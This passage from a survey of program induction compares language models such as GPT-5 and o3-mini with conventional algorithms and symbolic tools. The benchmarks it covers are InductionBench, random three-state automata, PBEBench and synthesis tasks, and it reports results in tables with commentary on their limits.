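A limit on program length rules out long lists. The rule about red cars takes 47 characters and each label takes 18, so the list is longer than the rule once there are three eastbound trains. But the limit has to be high enough to allow the target rule, so a list may still fit when the rule is complicated and there are few examples. Short programs can also be wrong. The programs that LeGris and colleagues found for people's mistakes were mostly shorter than the correct ones, so a strong preference for short programs could make this kind of error more common.

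Reading the program can expose problems that the other checks miss. For example, a program may pass every held-out case even though it compares colour numbers, lists particular cars, or has an exception for one demonstration. Reading takes time, and readers disagree about borderline cases. An evaluator can reduce the work by reading only programs that pass the automatic checks, and can turn each suspicion into a new test. If a program seems to identify the bottom shape by how much of its bounding box it fills, one grid with a nearly uncovered bottom shape will show whether it does.

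## How do language models compare with conventional algorithms for induction?

A language model may fail to find a rule because it has seen too few examples. If a conventional algorithm recovers the rule from the same examples, they contained enough information and the model failed to use it.

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, therefore chose rules that known algorithms are guaranteed to find, given enough examples. The rules change or delete letters in a string, depending on a few neighbouring letters, and fall into three classes. Suppose the rule is that a becomes b after a b:

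```
rule looks at the input:     baa -> bba
rule looks at the output:    baa -> bbb
```

The first a follows a b, so both kinds of rule change it. The second a follows another a in the input, so a rule that depends on the input leaves it unchanged. But the output so far is bb, so a rule that depends on the output changes the second a too. Rules in the remaining class apply from right to left and depend on the output to the right of each letter. For example, if a becomes b before a b, such a rule turns aab into bbb.

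All these examples have a window of k = 2, because what happens to a letter depends on that letter and one neighbour. For a rule that looks at the input, the outputs of all strings of up to k letters are enough to determine it. With an alphabet of a and b, that takes six examples:

```
a -> a     aa -> aa     ba -> bb
b -> b     ab -> ab     bb -> bb
```

An algorithm can compare the output for each string with the output for that string minus its last letter. Since *b* gives *b* and *ba* gives *bb*, an *a* after a *b* must become *b*. The other comparisons show no change, so this is the whole rule, and it holds for strings of any length.

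Hua and colleagues told the models the class, the window and the alphabet, and asked for the shortest list of changes that explained the examples. In their main tests, they gave twice the minimum number of examples. With four letters and an input-based rule, this is 40 for k = 2, 168 for k = 3 and 680 for k = 4.

The table shows the percentage of model answers that reproduced every example when the target rule combined three changes. Each cell gives figures for k = 2, 3 and 4.

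| Model | Looks at input | Looks at output on the left | Looks at output on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 90 / 80 / 10 | 100 / 70 / 10 | 100 / 50 / 30 |
| o1-mini | 80 / 10 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 / 10 / 0 | 30 / 20 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

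Each figure is based on only ten target rules, so small differences mean little. The paper's subtitle, "LLMs Fail in the Simplest Complexity Class", is too strong for o3-mini, which solved almost everything at k = 2. At k = 4 it found between 63% and 73% of the individual changes but rarely found a complete set that fitted every example.

A larger window also requires a much longer prompt, which could explain part of the drop. To separate the two effects, Hua and colleagues compared adding new examples with repeating the minimum set. Repetition lowered accuracy somewhat, but new examples lowered it far more, almost to zero at four or five times the minimum. Extra examples would not reduce the algorithm's accuracy, since they are consistent with what it has already inferred.

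Hua and colleagues also made a version that hides the class and the window, because they worried that a model could cheat by carrying out one of the known algorithms. But choosing a suitable algorithm and running it correctly would be a good way to find the rule. The results are old, since the newest model in the study is o3-mini, from January 2025.

### Random three-state machines

Known algorithms are less of a concern when language models are compared with a method that involves almost no reasoning. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) compared models with simple counts of which symbols follow which.

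Their hidden rules are finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. This one has three states, starts in state 0 and accepts only there:

```
state    reads a    reads b    reads c
0        0          1          2
1        1          2          0
2        2          0          1
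```

If a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, the machine accepts strings whose sum is divisible by 3, so it accepts bc but not bb. Gupta and colleagues picked the transitions at random, so most of their machines have no such simple description. A model is therefore unlikely to know their rules from its training data.

In one task, the model was given 30 ten-letter strings that the machine accepted and had to complete a new string so that the machine would accept it too. In the other, a 0 or 1 after each letter showed whether the machine would accept the string up to that point, and the model had to predict the last label. For the machine above, a short example would be b0a0c1a1b0a, where the missing label is 0.

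An n-gram method predicts the next symbol by finding earlier places where the last n - 1 symbols occurred and checking what came next. A 4-gram method searches for the last three symbols, b0a. They also occur at the start of the string, followed by a 0, so it predicts 0. The method doesn't track states. After 0b it can't always determine the next symbol, because the 0 could mean state 1 or state 2, and a b leads to acceptance only from state 2.

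Gupta and colleagues also tried every possible three-state machine, kept those that fitted the examples and combined their predictions by vote. The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Complete a string | Predict the last label |
|---|---|---|
| All three-state machines | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
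| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5, with the structure explained | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| Random string, or always the same label | 53.3 | 68.9 |

Without an explanation of the structure, every language model did worse than the 4-gram on both tasks. Size and reasoning ability didn't help much. Among the language models, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, scored highest on the labels. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines, but the gap between its score and the 6-gram's is too large to be due to chance.

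They conclude that language models can't generalise to entirely unfamiliar languages, but the second-last row casts doubt on this for GPT-5. GPT-5 did as well as an exhaustive search of every machine when the prompt stated that a three-state machine had produced the labels, and equally well when the prompt described a house with three rooms, red or green walls and portals between the rooms. So GPT-5 could find the machine, but only once the prompt described the kind of rule to look for. The exhaustive search also had that information, but the n-gram method did not.

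The explanation helped less with completing strings, where GPT-5 still scored slightly below the 4-gram. The examples in this task don't show whether the machine would accept a string partway through, so they provide less information about its states.

Even with the explanation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet can fail to work out what a machine does. Gupta and colleagues read 60 of its answers for the machine that checks sums. The model often stated correctly that an "a" changes nothing, but it never identified that the machine was adding.

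Trying every machine works here because there are only 78,786 of them. It also avoids the limit Gold proved, that accepted strings alone are not enough to learn regular languages in general. Larger machines need a better method, since there are 10^30 possible transition tables for machines with ten states and three letters. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that the classical algorithms also need rejected strings, or someone to answer queries.

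One of these algorithms, RPNI, starts with a tree-shaped machine that stores the examples, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains. It then shrinks what is in effect a lookup table into a rule by trying to merge pairs of states, keeping a merger if the smaller machine still classifies every example correctly.

### Replacements in the right order

For some kinds of rule, exhaustive search is impractical even when the learner knows exactly what kind of rule to look for. *PBEBench* (Naik, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that are each a list of text replacements applied in order. The idea comes from historical linguistics, where researchers explain how ancestral words became modern ones through a series of sound changes.

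The order matters because one replacement can create or remove text that another one needs:

```
a to b, then b to c:     ab -> bb -> cc
b to c, then a to b:     ab -> ac -> bc
```

In the first line, replacing a creates a second b, which then becomes c. In the second line, the new b appears too late to become c. The model receives only the first and last strings, so it has to infer the steps in between.

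A generator picks random strings of two to six letters, then picks replacements with up to three letters on each side. In the main benchmark, each problem has 50 input-output pairs. The text to replace must occur in the strings, which leaves at most about 750 choices, but there are about 143,000 possible texts to replace it with. The first replacement alone therefore has up to 100 million options. A practical search would have to skip almost all of them, for example by trying only replacements that bring the inputs closer to the outputs. Naik and colleagues did not test a conventional search, so their results show how models perform on longer rules but not whether an algorithm would do better.

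The table gives the percentage of problems solved. An answer counts if any attempt reproduces all 50 outputs.

| Replacements in the rule | gpt-oss-120b, 32 attempts | GPT-5, one attempt | GPT-5, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | | |
| 10 | 84.4 | 93.8 | |
| 15 | 50.0 | | |
| 20 | 4.7 | 15.4 | 33.8 |
| 25 | | 5.5 | 14.1 |
| 30 | | 1.2 | 4.7 |

GPT-5 used high reasoning effort for ten replacements and medium effort for the longer rules. With eight attempts it solved 43.8% of the problems with 20 replacements. (The paper's text gives this figure for four attempts, but its detailed results show that it took eight.)

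Some decline is inevitable, because a longer rule has more replacements to get wrong. If GPT-5 had an independent 91% chance of getting each replacement right, it would solve about 15% of problems with 20 replacements, 10% with 25 and 6% with 30. Its actual scores fell faster, so each replacement seems to get harder to find as the rule grows.

Naik and colleagues attribute the difficulty to interactions between replacements. To test this, they gave models the correct replacements in the wrong order, using short rules of two to five replacements. GPT-5 restored a working order 99.7% of the time, but solved only 72.4% of similar problems when it also had to find the replacements. GPT-5 can therefore order a short list easily, but has more trouble finding replacements whose effects are partly hidden by later steps. Weaker models also struggled with the order. Qwen2.5-32B restored it in 31% of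 cases and solved 3% of the full problems.

The 72.4% may be too low, because GPT-5 could use only 8,192 tokens per answer. On rules with ten replacements, the same limit left 61% of its answers empty at medium effort. Doubling the limit raised its score from 39% to 81%.

However, PBEBench has no held-out cases, so all these scores count programs that fit the given examples but may fail on new strings. Models often succeeded with fewer or simpler replacements than the generator had used. This difference would matter to a linguist, because a shorter list of replacements that happens to fit 50 words may not be the true history of a language.

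Real sound changes were harder for the open models that Naik and colleagues tested. They made 21 problems from six pairs of languages, such as Hawaiian and the ancestor of the Austronesian languages. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, solved a third of the problems with 32 attempts at each.

### GPT-5 against symbolic tools

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared two models directly with specialised tools. These tools are called symbolic because they search through programs or logical formulas without a neural network. The comparison covers four kinds of task:

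- Build a controller that obeys rules about events over time.
- Write a function that satisfies logical conditions, usually with a grammar that limits the code.
- Fill in missing parts of a protocol that several computers follow.
- Complete recursive functions for data such as lists and trees.

Most of these tasks specify what the program must do instead of giving examples, so they are not induction. Only the recursive function tasks combine some input-output examples with general conditions. The study is therefore better evidence about searching for a program than about choosing between rules that fit the examples.

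A verifier checked the models' answers. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could keep trying until the time limit, usually ten minutes. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| Functions with logical conditions | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
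| Protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

The symbolic tool won clearly only on controllers, and even there the gap is a little smaller than it looks. The verifier ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's answers and 41 of GPT-5's. Egolf and colleagues counted ltlsynt's as correct, because the tool guarantees correctness, and GPT-5's as failures. If all 41 were right, GPT-5 would have 270 correct answers, still far fewer than ltlsynt.

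The notation also made a large difference. GPT-5 wrote its 229 controllers in a format called SMV. When it had to use AIGER, a lower-level format for circuits, it solved only 150 problems, and 145 of its answers had syntax errors.

The symbolic tools were faster than GPT-5 on all four tasks. On problems they solved, cvc5 averaged 1.8 seconds and GPT-5 averaged 28.7. For controllers, the averages were 4.6 and 107 seconds. GPT-5 cost about 9 cents per controller problem and 2 cents per problem for both kinds of function, while the symbolic tools ran on ordinary processors.

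Repeated attempts helped Qwen less than their number suggests, because it received no feedback and often wrote the same program again. On one recursive function, it made 516 attempts but produced only two different programs. A symbolic search avoids this repetition by trying a new candidate each time. Still, Qwen solved 39 of the 42 recursive functions, usually on its first attempt, while Cataclyst typically went through more than a hundred candidates.

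The two approaches also differed in which problems they solved. GPT-5 solved ten of the function problems that cvc5 missed, and all but one of the 148 were solved by at least one method. It would be sensible to run a fast symbolic tool first and then use a model on the problems that remain.

### A suitable language and a small search

Each symbolic tool in that comparison handles one kind of task, whereas GPT-5 attempted all four kinds with only a change of prompt. Cataclyst also received a sketch of each function and a list of the expressions that could fill the gaps in the sketch. Someone had to write these sketches and lists, which left Cataclyst much less to search.

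Such restrictions can make a model solve fewer problems. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the grammar for protocols, GPT-5 solved 149 problems instead of 136, more than PolySemist's 140. This was an easier task, but it may be closer to what a user wants if any correct program will do. But a restricted language also protects against odd programs that fit a few examples by accident, as it did in Flash Fill.

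Model-guided search, described earlier, is meant to combine the benefits of language models and conventional algorithms. Work on such combinations continued in 2026 with *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* and *ReaComp*, which turns a model's reasoning into symbolic solvers.

A coding agent could write the conventional algorithm itself. Trying all 78,786 three-state machines on 30 strings of ten letters takes about 24 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a minute. The scores in the four studies probably understate what a coding agent of late 2026 could do on the same tasks, because none of the studies let a model run its own code while it worked on a problem, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The agent would still have to work out that the strings came from a small machine, which GPT-5 did not reliably do without a hint.
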